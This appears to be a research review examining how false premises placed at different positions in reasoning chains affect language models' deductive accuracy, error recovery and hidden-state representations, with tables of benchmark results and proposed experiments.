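
> If all siameses are cats, then all pines are evergreens.
> If all pines are evergreens, then all cats are siameses.

In textbook logic, a conditional is false only when its condition is true and its result is false. The first link is therefore true and the second is false. Adding more true statements gives

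p → x₁ → x₂ → … → xᵢ → q

where every x is true. If p is true and q is false, the false link is always the last one, xᵢ → q, however long the chain is. Even if p is false, the added statements are all true, so the only unbelievable statement a model can derive along this chain is its endpoint.

The depth result therefore compares chains that have different numbers of true steps before a false conclusion. It suggests that adding true steps doesn't make the false conclusion much harder to accept. It can't show what happens when a false statement comes earlier, because none of the lengthened chains have one there.

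#### Flagging the conflict first

Joishy and colleagues then tried a two-part prompt called Flag & Reason. In the first message, they asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, without showing it the premises. In a second message in the same conversation, they presented the full argument and asked whether the conclusion followed. This reduced the average gap from 14 points to 7 and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. GPT-4o improved from 86.8% to 99.7% on Hierarchical Syllogisms. The benefit disappeared when both questions were in a single message.

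To study why Flag & Reason worked, the researchers removed individual sentences from the models' reasoning, let the models continue from there, and measured how much the rest changed. With the ordinary prompt, sentences where the models recalled facts or expressed uncertainty strongly influenced what followed. With Flag & Reason, sentences where the models planned or made a deduction mattered more.

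The improvement was less consistent than it appears from the averages. On CounterLogic, accuracy rose by about 5 points on valid arguments but by only 1 point on all arguments, from 82.6% to 83.6%. Half of the arguments are invalid, so accuracy on those must have fallen by 3 or 4 points. Part of the gain probably came from models accepting more arguments, whether or not they were valid. Five of the 11 models did slightly worse overall.

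The prompt is also designed for conflicts at the final conclusion. If a chain includes the rule that all cats are birds but concludes that Fae is an animal, a model asked about the conclusion will correctly label it true without mentioning the conflict. Testing the method on intermediate conflicts would require asking about the false rule instead.

### How small the effect became in strong models

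Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They defined the content effect as

Δ = accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict

Logic and belief agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid one has an unbelievable conclusion. The average effect was 10.8 points, but it was below 2 points for four of the most accurate models. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

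| Model | Agree | Conflict | Effect (points) | Valid arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | +7.9 | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | 16.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | 93.1% |

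The large effects in the weaker models are probably exaggerated. Three-quarters of the syllogisms have conclusions that are unbelievable or use nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues put both kinds in the same group. Their totals imply this breakdown:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable or nonsense conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A model that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree (78%) and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict (26%). Its content effect would be 52 points, despite ignoring the content. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so most of its 47-point content effect may come from a tendency to reject arguments. Gemma 3 27B accepted too many arguments, which produces an effect in the opposite direction. These biases have little influence on the content effects of the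 strongest models, because those models were nearly always right in both groups.

A larger test supports the result for strong models. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini accepted 99.7% of them, GPT-4o 79.5% and GPT-4-turbo 59.5%. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, accepted only 7.2%.

Since "yes" is always the correct answer, a model could score 100% by accepting everything. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model does this, however. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 98.6% of the Japanese syllogisms but almost never accepted an invalid one in the test by Poddar and colleagues.

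GPT-5-nano scored much higher when it reasoned more before answering, with 98.8% at medium reasoning effort and 69.2% at the lowest setting. Qwen3-32B scored over 99% with its thinking mode on or off. An experiment on conflict position should therefore report the reasoning setting and test more than one. Asking a model for steps isn't enough to remove the bias, since *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that step-by-step answers often kept the bias of direct ones.

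All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. Short syllogisms are probably now too easy to reveal a content effect in the best models, though longer or less familiar problems might still reveal one.

Belief can still matter when the task is to revise a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tests defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. It found statistically significant confirmation bias, a tendency to keep a prior belief despite new evidence against it, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias was smallest in Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on, where the gap on one type of problem was 0.8 percentage points.

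### When part of the chain comes from memory

Syllogism prompts contain everything the model needs, but Yamin and colleagues tested prompts that supply only one link in a chain of cause and effect, so the model has to recall the rest. In one chain, excessive rain causes flooding, and flooding damages infrastructure. In the conflicting version, the model must assume that excessive rain causes desert expansion and answer whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is yes, because a larger desert means more cacti.

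They compared four kinds of premise. The accuracies below are for models without extra training on such questions, and guessing would score 50%.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | Excessive rain causes flooding | 90–100% |
| Adds a new link | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60–75% |
| Replaces a known link | Excessive rain causes desert expansion | Near 50% |
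| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

GPT-5 with its thinking mode on was also close to chance when the premise replaced a known link. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy to about 90% on new links but improved it only slightly on replaced ones.

This seems to contradict the near-perfect syllogism scores from the same period. The need to use memory may explain part of the difference. A model has to set aside one fact about rain while still using remembered facts about deserts, and nothing in the prompt marks where the assumption ends. The wording may also contribute. The question is whether the first event would "logically cause" the second, and the direct version includes an invitation to extrapolate beyond the given context. Unlike the CounterLogic prompt, this one has no instruction to ignore real-world knowledge. An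 answer of no may therefore reflect a reading in which the assumption doesn't change what rain does to cacti.

The replaced link in these chains is always the first one, and the conclusion usually sounds wrong too. They resemble the Fae chain in which all cats are insects, which has an early false rule and a false ending. There are no matching chains in which the conflict comes late.

*CRiT-QA* uses fully counterfactual chains and puts all the facts in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's exact-match score fell from 59.1% with the original passages to 50.9% with the counterfactual ones, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 35.0% to 24.8%. An AI model rewrote the passages, so differences in the writing may have contributed to the drops. The new names were also fictional, so these problems mix false and invented chains.

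With distractors included, Qwen2.5-7B scored 22.8% on two-hop, 17.0% on three-hop and 12.8% on four-hop questions. Longer questions are harder anyway, and in this set they also have more distractor chains, so the drop doesn't show that false facts do more harm in longer chains.

### Experiments that change the position

No published experiment appears to vary only the position of a belief conflict, and most designs keep that position fixed. Zhang changed the fact that contained the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) similarly replaces the answer to a two-hop question with another of the same type wherever it occurs in the supporting paragraphs.

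The closest test with a false premise in the prompt is still the one by Yamin and colleagues, whose small models did better on second-hop conflicts because they copied from the premise. Two further results suggest that the training caused this problem:

- When Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write out both hops, with no false premise, they reached 100% accuracy. Learning a new task didn't by itself make them forget how to combine facts.
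- When the false premises were part of the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three types of question. The models could then handle conflicts at both hops and ignore irrelevant premises.

So the difference between hops depended on when these models first encountered false premises, and wasn't a fixed limit. Larger models may behave differently, since Yamin and colleagues found that the commercial models relied too much on memory and the small ones too much on the prompt.

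#### Editing the first or second fact

Knowledge editing is another way to compare positions. Researchers change the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, rather than stating a false premise in the prompt. They then ask a question that requires both the new fact and an unchanged one. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a collection of such questions. For example, after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as the UK's head of government, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too.

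When a model reads a false rule, such as "all cats are birds", it can detect the conflict with its knowledge and reject the rule, whereas editing a fact changes the knowledge itself, although often incompletely. These editing experiments can therefore show whether the position of a changed fact matters, but not whether a false statement is harder for models to accept early or late in a chain.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares edits to the first and second hops in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. Its example is the question "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The original chain goes from the tallest building to the Burj Khalifa and then to the United Arab Emirates. A first-hop edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer becomes France. A second-hop edit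 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the answer becomes Spain.

They used a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a weight matrix W in one layer's MLP. It looks for the smallest change ΔW that satisfies

(W + ΔW)k = v

where k is the vector for the subject of the fact and v is the output that leads to the new answer. They tried different layers, and also made the same edit in several layers at once. The models had to answer directly, without writing intermediate steps.

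| Layers edited | Two-hop accuracy, first-hop edit | Two-hop accuracy, second-hop edit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

An edit in layer 5 worked much better at the first hop, and an edit in layer 20 worked better at the second. This is probably because the model identifies the building in its earlier layers and looks up the country in its later ones. The model may not identify the Burj Khalifa until after layer 5, which would be too late to use a new location stored there. If the new tallest building is stored in layer 20, the model retrieves it too late to look up its country.

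*CaKE* (2025) reports the same pattern for two editing methods. ROME, applied to early layers, did worse on second-hop edits, while WISE, which intervenes in later layers, did worse on first-hop edits. The effect of position therefore depends on where in the network the new fact is stored, and someone testing only one method could easily mistake this for a general rule about early and late hops.

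The comparison by He and colleagues also has other differences between its two columns. It used 240 questions for first-hop edits and 359 different questions for second-hop edits. With edits in layer 5, the models knew the unedited fact 90.8% of the time in the first group and 74.9% in the second. They recalled the edited fact 92.5% and 79.7% of the time. If success on the two facts were independent, two-hop accuracy would be about

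0.925 × 0.908 ≈ 84% for first-hop edits

0.797 × 0.749 ≈ 60% for second-hop edits

Actual accuracy was far lower in both cases, so most of the difficulty was in combining the facts. But the second group would have been harder even if position had no effect.

The reversal in the last row may be partly an artifact, because He and colleagues found that the models often gave the edited answer whatever the question was. After second-hop edits in six layers, accuracy on the unedited first fact dropped to 50.1%. A model that says "Spain" too readily gets the two-hop question about the Burj Khalifa right, while one that says "Eiffel Tower" too readily gets its question wrong, because the answer should be France. Copying gave late conflicts the same advantage in the experiment by Yamin and colleagues.

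#### Newer models show the same advantage for the answer

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used fine-tuning to edit facts in three newer open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models again answered without written reasoning. When the edited fact was the last in the chain, accuracy was between 81% and 89%. When an unedited fact followed it, accuracy was about 30%, down from 51% to 54% on the same chains with their original facts.

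The models had learned the new facts, recalling them 97% to 100% of the time when asked directly, and they could recall 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second hop. In 25% to 56% of the errors, they stopped halfway and gave the new intermediate entity as the answer. For example, when asked for the head of state of a person's new country, a model might name only the country.

To find out what had gone wrong, Shi replaced the hidden state at the intermediate entity with the one the original model has when it reads that entity's name. On one test format, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. The second hop still worked when given the right input. Fine-tuning had taught the model to say the new country's name without changing how it represented the country in the middle of a longer question.

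That explains why last-hop edits looked so easy. Fine-tuning had trained the model to produce the exact text of the answer, so a final edit may only require it to repeat the new fact, whereas an intermediate edit requires it to use that fact in a further step.

A fairer comparison would use three-hop questions and edit either the first or second fact, leaving the third alone so that the edited entity is never the answer. The experimenter could then ask the same questions and have the model write out its reasoning. Once a model has written down the intermediate entity, it can process that name from its first layer again, which should remove much of the disadvantage of storing a fact too early. If a position effect remained, the order in which the model uses its layers would be a much less likely explanation.

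## Shortcuts to a believable answer and recovery after an error

Language models often give correct answers without writing all the steps that should lead to them, and they sometimes return to correct reasoning after a mistake. Either behaviour could hide the effect of a false rule in the middle of a chain. But most of the evidence comes from problems without false rules, and some results that look like shortcuts have a simpler explanation.

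### Wrong turns and returns in PrOntoQA

InstructGPT, the 2022 model that Saparov and He studied most closely, rarely made an invalid step. On five-hop problems with invented names, 93.2% of its steps followed from earlier statements by modus ponens and 5.9% were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the gold chain was usually a valid but misleading hop, taken where more than one valid hop was available. In smaller models, it was more often an invalid step or a skipped hop.

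Belief can't explain these wrong turns because the names were invented, but they still provide a useful baseline. A model that replaces "all cats are birds" with "all cats are mammals" has made an invalid step. If a capable model's first departures change from wrong turns to invalid steps when a rule becomes false, belief is a likely cause.

The evidence for shortcuts is less direct. On the invented problems, only 2.4% of steps skipped a hop. Saparov and He thought that skipped hops explained the model's steady accuracy on longer chains with true ontologies. But a model that wrote out every hop and used its knowledge to choose the right branches could be just as accurate.

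InstructGPT sometimes recovered from errors, since some of its correct proofs contained misleading or invalid steps. The longer it had been off the gold chain after a misleading step, the less likely it was to return.

The falling return rate could mean that each extra step makes recovery harder, but a mixture of easy and hard problems would produce the same pattern. Suppose that 100 chains leave the gold chain. Half of them have a 50% chance of returning at each step, and the other half never return. Among the chains that have not yet returned, the return rate is 25% at the first step, about 17% at the second and 10% at the third, even though no individual chain's chance of returning changed.

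The 2026 paper *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* avoids this problem by taking one incorrect response to each of 131 mathematics questions and cutting it off at 10% of its length, 20%, and so on up to 90%. The model then writes 32 continuations from each point. Every question appears at every length, so a change in the mix of questions can't cause the recovery rate to fall. For the chain in which all cats are birds, an experimenter could supply "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a mammal", then a longer version that continues to "Fae is a vertebrate". The experimenter could then count how often the model goes back to write "Fae is a bird" after each version.

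Saparov and He also tried to teach InstructGPT to recover from errors by giving it worked examples that took wrong turns and then backtracked. The share of problems for which it produced valid proofs barely changed, from 54.5% to 55%. Sampling 40 proofs per problem and choosing the one with the most support gave 56%. Each test used only 100 problems, so they could have missed a real improvement of several points. Reasoning models now learn during training to revise their work, so these results may not apply to them.

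### TRACK and right answers with missing facts

Feng and colleagues published TRACK (Testing Reasoning Amid Conflicting Knowledge) in January 2026. It contains 500 multi-step questions based on Wikidata, 500 programming tasks and 500 mathematics problems, each requiring about four to five facts. One question is where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. If a model's stored answer for the prime minister is still Rishi Sunak rather than Keir Starmer, its reasoning will start with the wrong person.

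The test works as follows:

1. The researchers split each problem into its required facts and ask the model about each one separately.
2. They add the correct version of every fact the model got wrong to the prompt, and tell the model to update its knowledge.
3. They score the final answer and check whether the written reasoning contains every required fact. A response passes overall only if it meets both conditions.

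The table shows results for four of the eight models on the Wikidata questions.

| Model | Correct answer, no facts supplied | Correct answer, facts supplied | Overall pass, no facts supplied | Overall pass, facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% | 34.0% | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17.1% | 90.9% | 4.5% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.8% | 91.6% | 10.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% | 93.7% | 22.9% | 70.8% |

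The Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini used the supplied facts well, but Llama seems to have made little use of them. Gains were much smaller on the programming tasks, where GPT-4.1-mini's overall pass rate rose only from 35.9% to 36.8%. Irrelevant facts also lowered some models' performance. When the prompt combined the missing facts from all 500 Wikidata questions, Qwen3 1.7B's overall pass rate dropped from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%.

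#### Correct answers from outdated facts

When GPT-4.1-mini was given no facts, more than half of its correct answers came with reasoning that lacked at least one required fact. Some of these answers may be coincidences, as in the example about the presidents' spouses, where an outdated entity still leads to the correct answer.

Others may have been lucky guesses. The researchers told the models to always give an answer, and some questions ask for a language or a country of citizenship, where a common answer has a fair chance of being right.

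Alternatively, the model may have used a fact without writing it in the part that the judge scored. On the mathematics problems, turning on thinking mode raised Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy from 57.6% to 75.6%, but the proportion of responses containing every required fact fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. Ignoring more of the necessary facts probably didn't make the model better at mathematics, so it may have worked through them while thinking and then written a shorter solution.

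#### Failures that follow other failures

Feng and colleagues also supplied the missing facts in the prompt and traced what happened to each fact. Averaged over the models, direct failures (the first missing fact in a response) made up 7.9% to 14.6% of facts, depending on the type of problem, and error propagation (any later missing facts) made up 7.6% to 32.2%.

A problem can have only one direct failure, so the share of problems with one is higher than these percentages. If every problem needed four facts, rates of 7.9% and 14.6% would mean that about 32% and 58% of problems had a direct failure. Direct failures affected facts the models already knew as well as facts they had got wrong, so a conflict with prior knowledge can't explain all of them.

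Feng and colleagues describe the later failures as a cascade caused by the first one, but they define these failures only by their order. Under this definition, a model that answers a four-fact question in one line and writes none of the facts has one direct failure and three propagated ones, even though it took a single shortcut. Showing that the first error caused the others would require correcting it and checking whether the model then wrote the later facts.

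TRACK can't measure recovery, because its judge accepts corrected facts. The judge's instructions include an example of recovery, in which a model writes that Sunak is prime minister, notices the supplied fact about Starmer, and gives Starmer's wife as its final answer.

#### Why outdated knowledge differs from a false rule

TRACK supplies true facts that conflict with a model's outdated or mistaken knowledge. A model can accept that the UK has a new prime minister and update its beliefs. But it has no reason to believe that cats are birds, and has to reason from that rule while knowing it is false. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

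A model that gives a wrong answer in the first stage may be guessing rather than expressing a contrary belief. For example, it may not know who runs a company but give a name because the researchers asked for one. TRACK therefore mixes conflicts with gaps in knowledge, and filling a gap should be easier than overriding a belief.

### Whether a written step depends on its premise

Even a complete chain may not show how a model reached its answer, because the model can quote a rule without using it. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) tests for this by changing one premise, rerunning the problem and checking which written steps change. The audit covered 50 PrOntoQA problems with three to five hops, all of which GPT-4o answered correctly.

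The main test renames a category everywhere in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that Stella is a bonkus and that all bonkuses are bunkuses. If "bunkus" is renamed "zqbunkus" and the model is using the rule, its next statement should change to "Stella is a zqbunkus". As a control, Nakamura also replaces "all" with "every", which keeps the premise's meaning and so should not change the conclusion. A step counts as dependent on a premise if renaming changes the step and rewording doesn't.

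Nakamura compared the audit's results with the gold chains. Of the dependencies it reported, 79.4% were real (its precision, P), and it found 82.0% of all the real ones (its recall, R). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) ≈ 0.81

Self-consistency, a simpler method that samples several responses and checks whether they agree, scored only 0.34. It can show that a step is stable but not which premise the step depends on.

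In the audit, 33 of the 50 correct solutions (66%) contained a step that didn't change when a premise it needed was altered. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". In all 33 cases, though, the premise was the given fact, such as "Stella is a bonkus". If "zqbonkus" replaces "bonkus" throughout the prompt, Stella is a zqbonkus and zqbonkuses are bunkuses. It still follows that Stella is a bunkus, so a model that used the given fact correctly would write the same conclusion.

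Because of this blind spot, which Nakamura acknowledges, the 66% figure isn't evidence of shortcuts. The figure also depends on the details of the method. It was 28% before Nakamura corrected two errors in the procedure, and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The test detected all 150 dependencies for premises that determine the category in the next step. GPT-4o's written steps therefore responded to the rules, which is evidence against shortcuts on these problems. Random variation in GPT-4o's output caused 36 of the audit's 39 false reports of a dependency.

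The names in these problems were invented, so the model had no beliefs about them to rely on. To apply the same test to a false rule such as "all cats are birds", an experimenter could replace "birds" with "reptiles" in every rule. This keeps the conflict with the model's beliefs, which an invented word like "zqbird" would remove, and still leads to "Fae is a vertebrate". A model that follows the rules should switch from "Fae is a bird" to "Fae is a reptile". A model that writes "Fae is a mammal" both times is relying on what it knows about cats.

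### Confirmation bias before and after the reasoning

When a model already favours an answer, that preference can influence the reasoning it writes, the answer it draws from that reasoning, or both. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate the two stages with the formula

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

where Q is the question, R the written reasoning and A the answer. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

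To estimate a model's beliefs, they measured the probability it gave each option before any reasoning. They then calculated the strength of the belief from the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over n options:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

H is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 if it gives them all equal probability. With five options, a model that gives one of them 96% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.14, which indicates a strong belief.

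When models held stronger beliefs, they wrote shorter reasoning that focused more on the favoured answer and less on why the others were wrong. Their reasoning was also more likely to support their original choice. A model that took a shortcut by settling on an answer and then writing a justification for it would produce this pattern. But the pattern could also appear because models are more confident about easy questions, which need less explanation.

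The researchers tested the second stage more directly by giving one model another model's reasoning. They selected questions where the reasoning contained enough information to settle the question and supported a different answer from the one the model had favoured. The table shows how often the model accepted the answer the reasoning supported.

| Questions | Model answering | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
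|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo 2 7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral 7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo 2 7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral 7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

Rejecting the conclusion of the reasoning resembles a reversal in a final conflict, where a model derives that Fae is a plant and then answers no. The similarity is limited because common-sense reasoning rarely proves its conclusion, so a confident model may be right to reject another model's argument. Confidence does not justify rejecting a conclusion that follows by modus ponens.

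Deduction problems may also reduce the bias, because they state every premise. Writing out its reasoning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on StrategyQA questions by 7.4 points when the necessary facts were provided, compared with 3.5 points when they weren't. Llama 3 8B also gained more from reasoning when it had the facts, but OLMo 2 7B gained slightly less with them than without.

### Recalling an intermediate fact without writing it

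A model that leaves out a step may have worked it out internally rather than taken a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such internal reasoning in three LLaMA 2 models. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this one, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name.

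For the first hop, they took the hidden state h_ℓ at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly it predicted the first token of Stevie Wonder's name:

recall = log softmax(LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U), read off at the token for "Stevie"

LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, the matrix W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model identifies the singer internally, recall should be higher for "Superstition" than for a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". It was higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

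For the second hop, they altered the hidden state to increase the model's recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it made for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened about 60% of the time. Both effects appeared together for about 40% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

If the two effects were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so the overall figure doesn't show that the model connected the hops. The evidence was much stronger for up to 23% of question types, where both effects appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

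Newer models can answer some of these questions without any written reasoning. In January 2026, Redwood Research reported tests in which models had to answer immediately. For one question, they had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

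A correct answer of this kind doesn't prove that the model used the intermediate fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without knowing the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

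Invented facts are another way to rule out this association. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o, that learned such facts through fine-tuning. Without writing any steps, they couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Similarly, a model might, without writing the steps, combine one false rule with true rules it already knows. The comparison is loose because the model would get the false rule from the prompt, not from training.

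In the chains about Fae, the type of conflict determines whether unwritten reasoning can be told apart from a shortcut based on knowledge of cats. In the dog chain, where all cats are dogs, a model that writes "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a vertebrate" may have applied the false rule without writing it down or used its knowledge of cats. In the insect chain, the rules lead from cats to insects, arthropods and invertebrates. A model that goes straight to "Fae is an invertebrate" can't have relied on its knowledge of cats, because cats are vertebrates. It has either followed the false rule without writing the result or picked up the answer from the wording of the prompt. Breaking a link in the chain would help to decide between these two explanations.

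### Recovery from a planted error

Natural errors are hard to study because they occur at different places in different problems. Researchers can instead plant an error in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) did this with three open models. They took problems a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model finish from there.

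The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam-style questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains harder reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

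Gemma and Llama were more likely to be misled on tasks that were harder for them. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high, because human annotators found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, did best on the two harder sets. This may reflect a habit of checking its work, but Jia and Mu altered only the solution the model wrote after it had finished thinking. If that thinking was still in its context, the model could have copied the correct answer from there.

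#### Silent bypass or correction

When the final answer was still right, Jia and Mu tried to distinguish models that explicitly corrected the error from those that silently ignored it. They used an AI judge, and the share of these cases it classed as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on which of four sets of instructions they gave it. The judge agreed best with human annotators when its instructions required a clear correction.

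This is another reason to count a recovery in a conflict chain only when the model writes the statement it missed.

#### Early errors did more harm

Jia and Mu placed errors a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the solution. Gemma's final answer was wrong 33.5% of the time after an early error, 27.4% after one in the middle and 22.5% after a late one.

Early errors did the most harm. They would have done the least if models had a fixed chance of noticing a mistake at every later step, because they leave the most time for recovery. One likely reason is that more of the remaining work depends on an early error. A late error also comes after the model has written most of a correct solution, which it can use to find the right answer. Error position was also partly confounded with task difficulty, because chains on harder tasks tended to be longer.

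This result doesn't predict what will happen with an early false rule. Jia and Mu measured harm by counting wrong final answers. When the conflict is at an intermediate step, that count would miss many errors, because a model can build on a mistake at the first hop and still answer correctly.

#### Noticing an error and fixing it

A model may fail to recover from a mistake because it doesn't detect it or because it can't fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) separates these two problems in four open models, using more than 15,000 written solutions. The models' main weakness was failing to detect errors while writing, but even once an error was located, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Inserting an expression of low confidence into the reasoning steered them away from mistaken paths.

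A similar check would be easy to add to a conflict chain. If a model writes "Fae is a mammal", the experimenter can point to that sentence and ask the model to continue. A model that then writes "Fae is a bird" was able to follow the rule but hadn't detected its mistake. If it still writes "mammal", the error wasn't just a failure to detect the mistake.

A model may also recover from an error and reach the right answer without ever correcting the error in its written thinking. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) places an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a reasoning model's thinking, then compares both the later thinking and the final answer with the correct result. Checking them separately can identify such cases.

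#### When belief does the correcting

A planted arithmetic error contradicts both the problem and what the model knows, so the model's knowledge helps it recover. When the problem includes a false rule, the mistake is a believable statement such as "Fae is a mammal", which the model's knowledge does not contradict. A model that recovers well from ordinary errors may therefore not recover as well from errors in belief conflicts.

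*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a correction guided by belief. The researchers gave misleading reasoning to models that answer questions about images. In one self-correction, a model reasons that a kite is usually high in the sky and so is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball. It uses general knowledge about kites without checking the picture. The same reasoning would have produced an error if the picture had shown a kite on the ground.

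Tests of false premises often reward the model for rejecting the premise, but in a deduction problem the correct response is to follow it. A model that objects to "all cats are birds" and stops would do well on a test of factual correction and fail the deduction. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses 300 false premises, including one in a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019. Models often carried out routine requests like this one without correcting the premise, even when they knew it was false, so a model's failure to object to a false rule isn't evidence that it believes the rule.

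No published experiment appears to measure how often recent reasoning models return to a false rule after departing from it. A simple way to measure this would be to plant errors in the chain where all cats are birds, inserting "Fae is a mammal" into half of the solutions and "Fae is a fish" into the other half. The two errors are equally wrong because neither follows from the prompt, and they leave the final answer unchanged because mammals and fish are both vertebrates. If models returned to "Fae is a bird" more often after the fish error than after the mammal error, their beliefs would be affecting which errors they correct.

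## Labelling hidden states by step or by answer

When a model goes straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a vertebrate", its written reasoning doesn't show whether it used the rules in between. Its hidden states might show this, but a probe can detect only what its training labels describe. If the experimenter labels every hidden state with the truth of the final conclusion, the probe is trained to detect that truth, even when the belief conflict is at an earlier step.

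### What the labels can describe

A step-level label describes one statement in the chain. Four are useful here:

- **Derivable:** the statement follows from the prompt. The proof checker by Saparov and He can decide this for any statement, including one outside the gold chain.
- **Believable:** the statement is true in the real world as the model knows it. The program needs a list of facts about the categories, and the experimenter has to check that the model agrees with them.
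- **On the gold chain:** the statement is one of the hops in the program's own solution.
- **Written by the model:** the statement appears in the model's reasoning. This label comes from the model's output, while the generator can supply the other three.

No two of these labels always agree. One example is the chain in which all cats are birds, all birds are vertebrates and all vertebrates are animals, with the added distractor rule "all birds are feathered". The last column applies if the model replaced the false rule with "cats are mammals".

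| Statement | Derivable | Believable | On the gold chain | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a bird | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fae is feathered | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fae is a mammal | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fae is a vertebrate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fae is a fish | No | No | No | No |

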